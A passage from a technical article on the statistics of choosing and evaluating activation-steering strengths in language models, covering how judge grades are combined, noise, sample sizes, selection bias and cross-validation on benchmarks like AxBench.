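where c, r and f are the three grades and the bars mark averages. Take one answer with grades 2, 2 and 0 and another with 0, 2 and 2. The first is gibberish about the concept and the second is fluent and ignores it. Both score 0, but their average grades are 1, 2 and 1, and these combine to 1.2. Good concept grades from some answers have made up for bad ones in others, although no user would ever receive the combination.

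In the per-answer version, the average also limits the share of answers that can have scored above 0. With grades of 0, 1 and 2, the only possible scores are 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2, so an average of 0.44 means that at most 44% of the answers scored above 0. The AxBench average of 0.165 for autoencoder features means that at least 83% of the answers got a 0 on at least one of the three grades, even at the selected strengths.

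Published results differ in whether they combine grades before or after averaging over answers. Wu and colleagues combine the grades for each answer first, and Jørgensen and Hansen explicitly describe the same procedure. Arad and colleagues average each grade over a concept's five test answers, then take one harmonic mean per concept. With ordinary autoencoder features, they got 0.293 and 0.387 at two layers of Gemma 2 9B, where Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191 and 0.140. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the gap. Their order of averaging, different judge model and lower temperature of 0.7 could also explain it.

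This affects their main result, a two- to threefold improvement from selecting features by their effect on the output. They calculated that improvement by comparing their best scores, 0.546 and 0.470, with the scores from AxBench. The improvement over their own unselected features, which they scored in the same way, is smaller, at 1.9-fold for one layer and 1.2-fold for the other.

The order can even change which method wins. Heyman and Vandeputte train small modules that imitate what a prompt does to a model's activations, with a strength that varies from token to token. They publish the average grades on AxBench beside the combined scores, so one can redo the calculation. For Gemma 2 2B:

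| | Concept | Relevance | Coherence | Combined per answer | Combined from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.719 | 1.760 | 1.072 | **0.720** | 1.04 |
| Trained modules, all layers | 0.779 | 1.700 | 1.046 | 0.690 | **1.06** |
| Fixed vector, one layer | 0.588 | 1.630 | 0.944 | 0.504 | 0.89 |

The trained modules in the second row have the higher average concept grade, but prompting spreads its grades more favourably over the individual answers. (Another version of the modules, trained with a different objective, beats prompting in either order.)

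The order of averaging and combining also matters for the product. The average product over answers equals the product of the average grades plus the covariance of the two grades, and strong steering tends to make that covariance negative. Only the arithmetic mean is the same in either order. For choosing a strength, combining the grades within each answer before averaging is the better default, because it rewards single answers that are good in every respect. It also gives each answer its own score, which fits the definition of J. A harmonic mean of averages is not an expected score and can't be estimated without bias from a single answer.

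### A floor for coherence

The target in the last row of the table of targets is to maximise the concept grade among strengths with acceptable coherence. The two-step rule of Taimeskhanov and colleagues works the same way, but with a limit on cross-entropy instead. A threshold makes the trade-off explicit because the experimenter has to state how much quality is enough. Quality beyond the threshold doesn't affect the choice.

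Heyman and Vandeputte use bisection to find the strength where average coherence is 80 out of 100, then report how strongly answers show a personality trait at that strength. If the trait keeps growing with α while coherence falls, this is also the best strength that keeps coherence at 80 or above. In some of their curves, however, the trait and coherence fall together at high strengths. If coherence reaches 80 only in that region, a weaker setting would give both a stronger trait and higher coherence. Comparing all strengths that keep coherence at 80 or above is therefore safer than aiming for exactly 80.

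The level of the floor can also affect which method scores higher. Heyman and Vandeputte compare methods at a coherence of 80 and at the average coherence that prompting achieves, which is stricter in their data. On Qwen 2.5 7B, averaged over three traits, a difference of means scored 74.8 at a coherence of 80, and a fixed vector trained by gradient descent scored 70.9. At the stricter level, the difference of means dropped to 34.8 and the trained vector to 52.3.

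A single coherence floor for all concepts can be unreasonable. When Robertson and colleagues prompted Gemma 3 27B to show a concept, average coherence was 92 for "professional" but 48 for "self-deprecating" and 46 for "apathetic". Presumably a judge finds an answer that dismisses the question confused, even when the prompt asked for that behaviour. With a floor of 80, even prompting would fail for those two concepts. Setting each concept's floor relative to its coherence under prompting avoids this.

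A floor on average coherence also allows a few terrible answers if the rest are excellent. The alternative is to apply the floor to each answer, so that an answer scores its concept grade if its coherence is at least 80 and 0 otherwise. The target is then an expected score again. This rule is a little harsh on borderline answers, because an answer with a coherence of 79 scores 0, the same as gibberish.

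### When the average hides failures

J averages over prompts that may need different strengths. With the Eiffel Tower feature, a strength of 8 made Llama 3.1 8B answer "Who are you?" as if it were a large metal structure, and a strength of 11 produced repetitive gibberish on the same prompt. When the prompt asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect, and at 11 the response clearly referred to the tower.

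Part of the difficulty comes from the vector. Robertson and colleagues compared difference vectors for the same concept, computed from 100 questions and five pairs of instructions. On average, the question alone explained 42% of the variation in direction, the instruction pair alone explained 16%, and the combination of the two explained the rest. Concepts whose direction varied more between questions tended to have lower best scores (a rank correlation of −0.46). Changing α cannot fix this, because α only changes the vector's length.

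Suppose half of all prompts resemble the identity question and half the business question, with these invented expected scores:

| | α = 8 | α = 9.5 | α = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity prompts | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Business prompts | 0 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| J(α) | 0.75 | 0.70 | **0.80** |
| 10th percentile over prompts | 0 | **0.7** | 0 |

The average score is highest at strength 11, where half the prompts fail every time. A low quantile, such as the score that 90% of prompts reach or exceed, is highest at the compromise strength. The low quantile is the better target when every kind of user should get something acceptable. The average is fine when only the total matters, for example when someone generates many texts and keeps the good ones.

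Quantiles are hard to optimise. A quantile over prompts requires estimating the expected score for each prompt, which takes several answers per prompt. A quantile over single answers needs only one answer per prompt, but it is often useless. The 10th percentile, for example, is 0 at every strength where more than 10% of answers score 0, which would be nearly every strength on AxBench.

A failure rate is more practical. It is the expected value of a score that is 1 for a failed answer and 0 otherwise, so each answer provides an estimate of it. The experimenter can also decide what counts as failure. In a novelty chatbot, gibberish is a problem, but an answer that doesn't mention the lighthouse is harmless. If steering is meant to suppress a dangerous behaviour, the most important failures are answers that still show the behaviour, however fluent they are. Fan and colleagues' labels distinguish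 under-steered from over-steered answers, so an experimenter can limit the rate of one while reducing the other.

The score can also penalise failures. Suppose that at one strength 90% of answers score 2 and the rest are gibberish that scores 0, while at a weaker strength every answer scores 1.5. The stronger setting has the higher average, 1.8 compared with 1.5. If gibberish scores −4 instead, the stronger setting's average drops to 1.4, below the weaker setting's. The search method does not have to change, because the target is still an expected score, but rare answers with large penalties make estimates of that score noisier.

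## How much does one score tell, and what does it cost?

The four lighthouse answers at α = 6 scored 1.5, 0, 0 and 1.2. Their average is 0.68 and their standard deviation is 0.79. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of answers gives the standard error, the typical distance between such an average and the expected score. Here it is about 0.39, so J(6) could easily be 0.3 or 1.1. More answers would make the estimate more precise, but how much more depends on where the variation comes from.

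### Three sources of noise

Suppose an experimenter fixes α, draws one prompt, samples one answer and has the judge grade it once. The variance of the score is then a sum of three parts:

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_P^2 + \sigma_S^2 + \sigma_J^2$$

Here σ_P² is the variance of the expected score across prompts, σ_S² is the variance among answers to the same prompt, and σ_J² is the variance among repeated gradings of the same answer. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the noise of ordinary benchmarks the same way, but without a separate term for the judge.

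A small pilot can estimate all three variances. Half the average squared difference between two gradings of the same answer estimates σ_J². The same calculation for two answers to one prompt, each graded once, estimates σ_S² + σ_J². For answers to different prompts, it estimates σ². Subtracting the first estimate from the second gives σ_S², and subtracting the second from the third gives the variance between prompts.

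Yang and colleagues run their judge at temperature 0, which should make repeated gradings identical and σ_J² zero. The judge still makes mistakes, but it makes the same ones each time it grades the same text. Errors that differ between texts count towards the other two parts of the variance, where repeated grading can't reduce them.

### New prompts or more answers to old ones?

With n prompts, m answers per prompt and k gradings per answer, the variance of the average score is

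$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat J) = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{nm} + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{nmk}$$

Extra gradings shrink only the last term. Extra answers to the same prompts shrink the last two, and extra prompts shrink all three.

If the total number of answers N = nm is fixed, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat J) = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_J^2/k}{N}$$

The second term is now the same however the experimenter divides the answers among prompts. The first is smallest when n = N, which means one answer per prompt. For an invented example, let σ_P² = 0.09, σ_S² = 0.08 and σ_J² = 0.015:

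| 100 answers, divided as | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 1 answer each | 0.043 |
| 20 prompts, 5 answers each | 0.074 |
| 10 prompts, 10 answers each | 0.100 |
| 100 prompts, 1 answer each, 3 gradings per answer | 0.042 |

Ten answers to each of ten prompts give an estimate less than half as precise as one answer to each of a hundred prompts. Tripling the number of gradings barely improves precision, because little of the variance in this example comes from the judge.

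Repeating prompts makes sense when the collection runs out, or when the target concerns individual prompts, as a low quantile over prompts does. Otherwise there is little reason to repeat a prompt, since scoring a new one takes no more compute.

### Numbers from a steering benchmark

In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) report the noise in AxBench scores in unusual detail. Their method, FLAS, trains a small network that reads a description of a concept and moves the model's activations towards that concept in several steps. They tested it on Gemma 2 2B with 100 concepts held out from training. For each concept, the model answered each of 10 prompts once at temperature 1.0, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers.

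The average score was 1.015 on the scale from 0 to 2. Within a concept, scores had a standard deviation of about 0.43. This figure combines all three sources of noise, and with one answer per prompt there is no way to separate them. It implies the following precision for one concept at one strength:

| Prompts | Standard error | 95% interval | Chance of ranking two strengths correctly if they differ by 0.1 |
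|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | ±0.84 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.19 | ±0.38 | 64% |
| 50 | 0.06 | ±0.12 | 88% |
| 400 | 0.02 | ±0.04 | over 99.9% |

The last column assumes that each strength is tested on different prompts and that the averages are normally distributed, though normality is only a rough approximation in the first two rows. Choosing between two such strengths from one score is only slightly more reliable than tossing a coin. Using five prompts is not much more reliable, and Jin and colleagues used five to choose among 11 strengths for one of the methods they compared with their own.

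To detect a difference δ reliably, an experimenter needs

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2\times 0.43^2\times 2.8^2}{0.1^2} \approx 290$$

prompts per strength for δ = 0.1. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with a 5% rate of false alarms, and the 0.84 from 80% power, which means that the test finds a true difference of this size in 80% of experiments. The factor 2 appears because both averages are noisy. Halving δ quadruples the requirement, so a difference of 0.05 needs about 1,160 prompts per strength, while 0.2 needs only 73.

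The budget of 140 answers looks small compared with these numbers. With 70 prompts for each of two strengths, the test can detect a difference of about 0.20. With 10 prompts for each of 14 strengths, two strengths must differ by about 0.54 for the test to detect it. For comparison, FLAS beat prompting on this model by 0.25.

Using ten prompts per concept also makes concepts look more different than they are. The concept averages had a standard deviation of 0.24. Noise alone would produce about 0.14, so it accounts for roughly a third of the variance between the averages.

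FLAS is a learned method with high scores, and a fixed vector's scores may be noisier. The Eiffel Tower feature, for example, averages about 0.44. If a third of the answers from a vector like this score 1.3 and the rest score 0, the standard deviation is 0.61, and detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 590 prompts per strength.

### The noise changes with the strength

There is almost no noise in the flat regions at very weak and very strong settings, where nearly every answer scores 0. In between, some answers succeed and others fail. Suppose successful answers score 1.2, all others score 0, and the share of successes is q. The standard deviation is then 1.2√(q(1 − q)):

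| Share of successes | 2% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Standard deviation | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Answers until the standard error is a quarter of the expected score | 784 | 144 | 37 | 16 | 4 |

The score is noisiest where half the answers succeed. For an effective vector, this happens partway through the rise in success rate, as the concept starts to appear. If the success rate never reaches 50%, the best strength is also the noisiest. Relative to the expected score, the noise is greatest where the success rate starts to rise, which is where information about which direction to search is most useful.

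The variants of FLAS show the same pattern. Without the component that reads the concept description, the average score fell to 0.109 and the standard deviation within a concept was only 0.205. A version that moved the activations in a single step averaged 0.837 with a standard deviation of 0.519, and the full method averaged 1.015 with a standard deviation of 0.427. This evidence is indirect because Jin and colleagues varied the method while keeping the strength setting the same.

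### Testing two strengths on the same prompts

A search mostly needs to know which of two strengths is better, and for that it can reuse prompts. If both strengths answer the same n prompts, the experimenter can subtract the scores prompt by prompt and average the differences. The variance of the result is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{n}$$

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations at the two strengths and ρ is the correlation between their scores on the same prompt. An easy prompt raises both scores, and its easiness cancels in the difference. With equal standard deviations, the 290 prompts become 290(1 − ρ).

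The correlation is limited because the two strengths share only the prompt, while each answer has its own sampling and grading noise. If the strengths are equally noisy, ρ can be at most σ_P²/σ². With the invented variances above, this limit is 0.49, so pairing could at best reduce the number of prompts from 290 to 149.

Pairing by concept works the same way. Removing FLAS's self-attention component lowered its average over the 100 concepts from 1.015 to 0.969. Each average has a standard error of 0.024, so in an unpaired test the difference would be only 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. Jin and colleagues compared the two versions concept by concept and found a difference of 2.2 standard errors, which is significant at the 5% level. The two versions' scores must have had a correlation of about 0.6 across concepts.

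In Wang's example, two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark must differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired test to reach significance. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and so does averaging many answers per problem. Doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

Repeats can be valuable after pairing, because pairing cancels much of the variation between questions and leaves mostly sampling noise. Wang found this on most of the benchmarks examined. In one comparison of two training runs that started from the same model, the standard error due to the choice of questions was only about a sixth of the standard error due to sampling. A benchmark also has a fixed list of questions, so repeats are the only way to get more answers from it. Where new prompts are available, they are still better than repeats, but pairing reduces their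 advantage. At that ratio, five answers to each of 20 prompts give a standard error only 5% higher than one answer to each of 100.

Whether two strengths behave like two training runs depends on how far apart they are. Mostly the same prompts should succeed at neighbouring strengths. At distant strengths, the prompts that did better can become the ones that do worse, as happened between the identity and business prompts with the Eiffel Tower feature. The scores are then negatively correlated, and comparing the two strengths on the same prompts is noisier than using separate prompts for each.

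An experimenter could also reuse the random seed, so that both strengths draw tokens with the same random numbers. This helps only while the two answers stay identical or nearly so. After the first different token, the answers diverge, which is why Wang calls fixed seeds brittle.

Yang and colleagues use the same prompts for every method and strength within a concept. They compute confidence intervals by resampling the concepts while keeping the recorded scores fixed, and they state that the intervals leave out additional noise from generation and grading. Sharing prompts also doesn't correct errors in the absolute level of J, so if the ten prompts happen to be easy, every strength looks better than it is.

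### Errors that averaging does not remove

Let H(α) be the expected score that careful human graders would give, and b(α) the judge's average error, so that

$$J(\alpha) = H(\alpha) + b(\alpha)$$

If the judge's error b is the same at every strength, the best α does not change. If b varies with α, the peak of J shifts, and scoring more answers does not correct this. Suppose H(α) = H(α*) − 0.1(α − α*)², so that H is 0.1 lower one unit from its peak, and b rises by 0.05 per unit. Setting the slope of J to zero gives α − α* = 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, so the search settles a quarter of a unit too high. A judge that gives credit for scattered keywords could have this effect.

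AxBench checked its judge against five people, who each scored 30 steered answers. Yang and colleagues, who use the same judge model, report that the correlation was 0.58 between the judge and the people and 0.57 among the people. The judge therefore agrees with a person about as well as another person does, but that agreement is modest. A correlation of 0.58 means that one set of grades explains only about a third of the variance in the other, and for a single person's 30 answers its 95% interval is roughly 0.3 to 0.8. The correlation also doesn't measure b, because it would stay the same if the judge deducted half a point from every answer.

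The three judges that Robertson and colleagues compared often ranked different settings of layer and strength best, although their scores were highly correlated. When scores were averaged over the 100 or more answers at each setting, the correlations between judges were 0.82 to 0.94 for concept and 0.97 for coherence. These correlations include every setting from useless to excellent, but the choice depends on small differences among the best few. The rank correlations for coherence were only 0.52 to 0.76, because most settings scored between 90 and 100, where their order is nearly arbitrary.

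The examples printed by Jin and colleagues show another kind of error. The judge gave all nine answers, including three from the unsteered model, 1 out of 2 for fluency. If a judge never gives more than 1 for fluency, the combined score cannot exceed 1.5, however good the text is. A content filter blocked fewer than 0.2% of Jin and colleagues' judge calls, which is negligible for their concepts. Someone steering towards "evil" might lose many more calls, mostly at the strengths where steering works.

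A practical check is to read a few dozen answers from either side of the apparent optimum, or to have a second judge grade answers from only the best few strengths. Either check takes little work compared with the search.

### What a score costs

The cost of testing one strength is

$$C = n\,m\,(c_{\text{gen}} + k\,c_{\text{judge}})$$

where c_gen is the cost of generating an answer and c_judge the cost of grading it once. Robertson and colleagues report both. Generating 100 answers of up to 256 tokens took about 4 minutes for the Gemma models and 5 minutes for Llama 3.3 70B, which needed two GPUs. Grading them with a 12-billion-parameter judge took about half a minute. One trial of 100 answers therefore costs about 4.5 GPU-minutes with Gemma 3 27B and 10.5 with the Llama model.

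The whole project ran more than 30,000 such trials and used roughly 4,000 GPU-hours. Grading took only about 300 of those hours, and development and exploration took about 700. Generation took most of the rest, so a judge that needed less compute would have saved little.

At the Gemma 3 27B rates, testing 14 strengths with 10 prompts each takes about 6 minutes per concept. With 290 prompts each, which is enough to separate strengths 0.1 apart, it takes 3 hours. That is practical for one concept, but a benchmark of 500 concepts would take about 1,500 GPU-hours.

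The same costs determine how often to grade each answer. Minimising the variance for a given total cost gives

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_J^2}{\sigma_P^2+\sigma_S^2}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{gen}}}{c_{\text{judge}}}}$$

For the Gemma models, generation cost 8 times as much as grading. With this ratio and the invented variances, k* is 0.84, so one grading per answer is best. A noisier judge would justify two or three.

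### Cheap measures of the text

Some properties of an answer need no judge at all. One is repetition, the share of three-word sequences that repeat an earlier one:

$$\text{repetition} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different three-word sequences}}{\text{number of three-word sequences}}$$

The text "the light the light the light the light" contains six three-word sequences but only two different ones, so its repetition is 0.67. For short answers, values above 0.2 tend to indicate a problem.

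Another is surprise, the average negative log-probability that the unsteered model gives to each token of the steered answer:

$$\text{surprise}(y) = -\frac1L\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here L is the number of tokens and p₀ is the unsteered model's probability. The model can process the finished answer in a single pass, which is much faster than writing it. Low surprise means steering changed little, and very high surprise suggests gibberish. A good steered answer falls between the two. Surprise can miss endless repetition, because the model soon assigns high probability to a word that keeps repeating, so the two measures work best together.

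A third option is to count a keyword. In a sweep of strengths for the Eiffel Tower feature, the presence of "eiffel" correlated at only 0.45 with the judge's concept grade, partly because an answer can describe the tower without naming it. Repetition correlated at about −0.9 with both fluency and relevance to the instruction.

A correlation like that suggests using repetition to reduce noise. The standard technique is a control variate. Suppose c is a cheap measure whose true average μ_c at the current strength is known, and s̄ and c̄ are the averages over the n judged answers. The corrected estimate is

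$$\hat J_{cv} = \bar s - \beta(\bar c - \mu_c), \qquad \beta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}$$

and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat J_{cv}) = (1-\rho^2)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where ρ is now the correlation between s and c. For example, 50 judged answers average 0.60 and have an average repetition of 0.15, while a much larger unjudged set shows that the true average repetition is 0.10. The judged sample was unluckily repetitive, so its score is probably too low. With β = −2, the correction raises the estimate to 0.70.

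With ρ = −0.9 the factor 1 − ρ² is 0.19, as if each answer counted for five. But that correlation comes from the whole sweep, and the correction happens at one strength. Across a sweep, both quantities follow α. Weak steering gives fluent text without repetition, and strong steering gives repetitive nonsense. The covariance splits accordingly:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s,c) = \mathbb{E}_\alpha\big[\mathrm{Cov}(s,c\mid\alpha)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}_\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}[s\mid\alpha],\,\mathbb{E}[c\mid\alpha]\big)$$

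A control variate at a fixed strength can use only the covariance at that strength. Suppose that at every strength, fluency has a standard deviation of 0.4, repetition has a standard deviation of 0.1, and their correlation is −0.3. Suppose also that their means vary across strengths with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.3 and a correlation of −1. The correlation over the whole sweep is then −0.89, which suggests that the correction would remove 79% of the variance, but it removes only 9% at any single strength.

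The gain for the combined score may be even smaller. Near the onset, most zeros come from answers that never mention the concept, and those answers aren't repetitive.

The correction also requires μ_c, and estimating it takes extra answers that someone has to generate. If N answers exist and the judge grades n of them, the variance is about

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1-\rho^2}{n}+\frac{\rho^2}{N}\right)$$

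Leaving answers ungraded is worthwhile only if ρ² > c_gen/(c_gen + c_judge). If generating an answer costs 8 times as much as grading it, |ρ| would have to exceed 0.94 at a single strength, so it is better to grade every answer. Human graders might cost 20 times as much as generation, in which case a correlation of 0.22 is enough.

A measure that depends only on the prompt doesn't require the extra answers. One candidate is the probability that the unsteered model gives to words linked to the concept. The experimenter can compute it once for the whole collection of prompts and reuse its average at every strength. This measure can reduce only the noise caused by differences between prompts, but theory suggests it should help there, because prompts that already favour the concept need less steering.

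### Getting more scores for the same money

A 64-token answer takes about a quarter as long to generate as a 256-token one. The same generation time therefore covers four times as many prompts, which halves the standard error if the scores are equally noisy. But scoring short answers tends to select strengths that are too high for long ones. It is safest to use short answers to rule out clearly bad strengths and answers of realistic length to make the final choice.

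To avoid generating collapsed answers in full, a program can monitor repetition over the last few dozen tokens, stop when it passes a threshold and record a score of 0. If 70% of answers at a strong setting collapse and the program stops them by token 80 out of 256, it saves almost half the tokens at that setting. The experimenter should first check on some complete answers that the judge gives such texts a 0, since a threshold that stops answers too readily would lower the scores of stronger settings and push the search towards weak ones.

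Robertson and colleagues store the result of every setting they test and reuse it if a later search tries the same setting. This works well for them because they decode greedily and choose from a fixed list of strengths. A search over continuous values of α will almost never repeat a value exactly, so stored results will rarely be reused. If answers are sampled, a stored score is also only one draw, and counting it again as a replication would make the average look more certain than it is.

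Storing the processed prompt is less useful. The layers below the steered one process the prompt identically at every α, so a program could compute their outputs once and reuse them. But Jin and colleagues measured 35 milliseconds for reading the prompt on Gemma 2 2B and 34 for generating each new token, so reading the prompt takes under 1% of the time for a 128-token answer.

Generating answers in parallel saves much more time. At 34 milliseconds per token, a hundred 256-token answers take about 15 minutes one after another. Robertson and colleagues generated a hundred answers of up to that length from the same model in about 4 minutes, presumably by running many at once. Answers in the same batch can have different strengths, because the program can add a different multiple of v to each. A search that waits for each score before choosing the next α loses this time saving.

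## How reliable is trying a fixed list of strengths?

Most researchers use grid search, which means testing a list of strengths chosen in advance and keeping the one with the best average score. No test depends on another's result, so they can all run in parallel. But with only a few prompts per strength, the best average is partly luck, which affects both the reported score and the chosen strength.

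### Choosing on some prompts and reporting on others

AxBench set the pattern for much of the later work. Wu and colleagues split each concept's 10 instructions in half, chose whichever of 14 strengths had the best average score on one half, and reported that strength's score on the other half. They chose a strength separately for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen describe the method as using one strength for all features.

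When Arad and colleagues reran the benchmark, they also tested 14 strengths, from 0.4 to 100, and used five instructions to choose a strength and another five to evaluate it. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped features to 20 values, from 100 to 575 in steps of 25, and generated answers to 20 instructions at each value, for a total of 400 answers per feature, compared with 140 for Arad and colleagues.

Even without noise, a fixed list can fail because the working range may lie outside it or between two entries. The list from 0.4 to 100 jumps from 10 to 20 and then to 40. Fan and colleagues found concepts that go from under-steered to over-steered within a small range of strengths, which these jumps can skip completely, and testing more prompts would not fix that. The other list goes up in steps of 25, which raise the strength by 25% at the bottom of the list but only about 5% at the top.

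The same strength can also be large for one model and small for another. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, use the same 14 values from 0.4 to 100 on four models, with steering vectors of length 1. If the activations have norms like those in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, a strength of 100 is almost three times the activation norm in a Llama model but only 6% of it in a Qwen model. Their results fit this, since steering at high strengths moved a lot of probability to previously unlikely tokens in Llama and Mistral but much less in Gemma and Qwen, possibly because the list stops at too low a strength for those two.

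When the best-scoring strength is the lowest or highest on the list, the result may be unreliable. Arad and colleagues give examples of features with no measurable effect on the output. For three of them, the "optimal" strength is 0.2, the lowest value tried, presumably because every strength scored about the same.

Putting 0 on the list also helps, because it lets an experimenter check whether steering beats doing nothing. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, chose strengths for several steering methods on separate calibration data. In a test of control over hallucination in Llama 2 7B Chat, one method, based on principal component analysis, scored 0.36 at its chosen strength, while the unsteered model scored 0.59. Either the list had no setting close to zero, or the calibration data favoured a strength that failed on the test data.

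### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose all 14 strengths are equally good. Their measured averages still differ, and the experimenter picks the highest, which is probably a strength that had lucky answers. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the winner's average exceeds its expected score by

$$\text{selection bias} = e_K \times \mathrm{SE}$$

where K is the number of strengths, SE is the standard error of each average, and e_K is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For K = 14, e_K is 1.70. With five prompts per strength the standard error was 0.19 in the earlier example, so the winner looks about 0.32 better than it is, on a scale from 0 to 2.

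| Number of strengths | 2 | 5 | 14 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e_K | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.70 | 1.87 | 2.25 |
| Bias with 5 prompts each | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Bias with 50 prompts each | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The bias grows slowly with the length of the list and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts per strength. If the total number of answers is fixed, a longer list also leaves fewer prompts for each strength, so the bias grows faster. With 140 answers and the same noise, the bias is 0.13 for 7 strengths, 0.23 for 14 and 0.38 for 28.

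Testing every strength on the same prompts reduces the bias, because errors that all the strengths share cancel in the comparison. When scores on the same prompt have a correlation of ρ between strengths, the bias becomes

$$e_K \times \mathrm{SE} \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

The highest possible ρ in the earlier example is 0.49, which reduces 0.32 to 0.23. Unusually easy or hard prompts still shift the reported score, but this error averages out over many experiments.

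Averaging over concepts does not remove selection bias, because the bias has the same sign for every concept. A benchmark with 500 concepts gives a precise average, but if each concept's score is 0.2 too high, so is the average. The gap in AxBench between differences of means and autoencoder features was only 0.07, so a bias of 0.2 would matter a great deal. Wu and colleagues avoid this bias by reporting scores on the five instructions they did not use to choose the strength.

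### When the same answers choose and report

Not every experiment uses separate texts for choosing strengths and reporting scores. In their main experiment, before the AxBench comparison, Arad and colleagues tested 12 strengths on 50 short openings such as "I once heard that". They chose each feature's strength from the resulting texts and describe no separate texts for the reported scores. The resulting bias is fairly small because each strength was tested on 50 texts. Part of it also cancels because they compared their selected features with random sets of features put through the same procedure.

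The boost from picking the best strength cancels completely in a comparison only if both methods have the same noise. A method whose answers vary more gets a larger boost. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) steered Gemma 2 9B towards 10 AxBench concepts, using directions that an AI agent had built from a database of activations. They report that the best combined score for each concept averaged 0.20 for the agent's directions and 0.02 for autoencoder features. If the same answers were used to choose the strength and calculate the score, the first number is probably inflated more than the second, because a method that almost always scores 0 has very little noise. The gap is wide enough that the agent's directions would probably still score higher without this inflation, but the size of the gap is less certain.

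They also report the best concept score, 0.78 against 0.42. The best concept score can come from a different strength than the best combined score, because concept scores often keep rising after fluency has collapsed.

Methods with no strength to choose don't benefit from taking the best of several scores. Prompting is the main example, and Jørgensen and Hansen report its average over the 20 instructions. Jin and colleagues run FLAS at one fixed strength. Comparing either with a steering method that reports its best of 14 scores would favour the steering method.

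### Fresh prompts don't fix a wrong choice

Suppose five neighbouring strengths have expected scores of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7, and the other nine score close to 0. An experimenter tests each strength on five prompts and picks the one with the highest average score. If the averages have independent errors and a standard error of 0.19 each, the experimenter will pick the best strength only about 45% of the time. Otherwise, they will usually pick one of its two neighbours.

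On average, the chosen strength has a measured score of 1.11 but an expected score of 0.93. Testing it again on fresh prompts gives a more accurate score of about 0.93. That is still 0.07 below the 1.0 that the best strength would have scored, because retesting doesn't change which strength was chosen.

AxBench scores therefore estimate how well a vector performs when its strength is chosen using five prompts per candidate. They tend to underestimate the vector's performance at its best strength. The loss depends on the shape of J(α) and is largest when nearby strengths are clearly worse but noise can still make them look best. With two candidates and this standard error, the expected loss peaks at about 0.05, when their values of J differ by 0.2. It is lower for much smaller differences because a wrong choice hardly matters, and for much larger ones because a wrong choice is rare.

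Testing each strength on ten prompts raises the chance of finding the best one to 54% and reduces the loss to 0.05. If the correlation is close to 0.5, using the same prompts for all strengths helps about as much as doubling the number of prompts.

The score at one strength also helps estimate the scores at neighbouring strengths. When several strengths have nearly the same calibration score, Ding and colleagues prefer one in a stable region of high scores to an isolated peak. An experimenter could go further and replace each strength's score with the average of itself and its two neighbours. In the example, the best strength then beats a given neighbour 77% of the time instead of 64%, with no additional answers. But if a concept works at only one strength on the list, averaging would hide the peak.

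Even a well-chosen strength may not suit other kinds of prompts, and testing it on fresh prompts from the calibration distribution would not reveal this. Ding and colleagues kept the calibrated strength fixed and changed the prompts, for instance by adding a role for the model to play. In the hallucination test on Llama 2 7B Chat, a vector built from contrasting examples raised the control score from 0.59 to 0.78, but adding the role reduced it to 0.67.

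### Using each prompt for both purposes

Splitting 10 instructions into two halves wastes information, since each half does only one job. Cross-validation lets every prompt do both. Shafran and Geva apply it to 16 neutral openings, such as "The main takeaway is". At each of the 14 strengths, the model continues every opening with up to 50 tokens, and a judge grades the concept and the fluency. The procedure is then:

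1. Divide the 16 openings into five groups, called folds. (The paper prints sizes of 4, 3, 3 and 3, presumably leaving out another 3.)
2. Set one fold aside and find the strength with the best average score on the other four.
3. Record the scores of that strength on the fold that was set aside.
4. Repeat for each fold, which gives one score for every opening, and average the 16 scores.

Each opening is scored at a strength chosen without using that opening, so the average isn't inflated by selecting a strength that scored well partly by luck. Each choice uses 12 or 13 openings and the final average uses all 16, whereas splitting the openings in half would leave 8 for choosing the strength and 8 for the average.

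The five rounds may select different strengths, so the final average measures the selection procedure rather than any one value of α. Someone who wants to use the model should choose a strength again using all 16 openings, and can expect a score about as good as the cross-validated one or slightly better.

Jørgensen and Hansen divide their 20 instructions into four parts, then choose each strength using 15 instructions and evaluate it on the other 5. They repeat this with 10 different random divisions, so the result doesn't depend on one particular division. But all 40 choices still use the same 20 instructions, so they will all be affected if those instructions are unrepresentative.

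| | Strengths | Prompts used to choose | Prompts used to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 14 | 5 | 5 others |
| Arad and colleagues, AxBench | 14 | 5 | 5 others |
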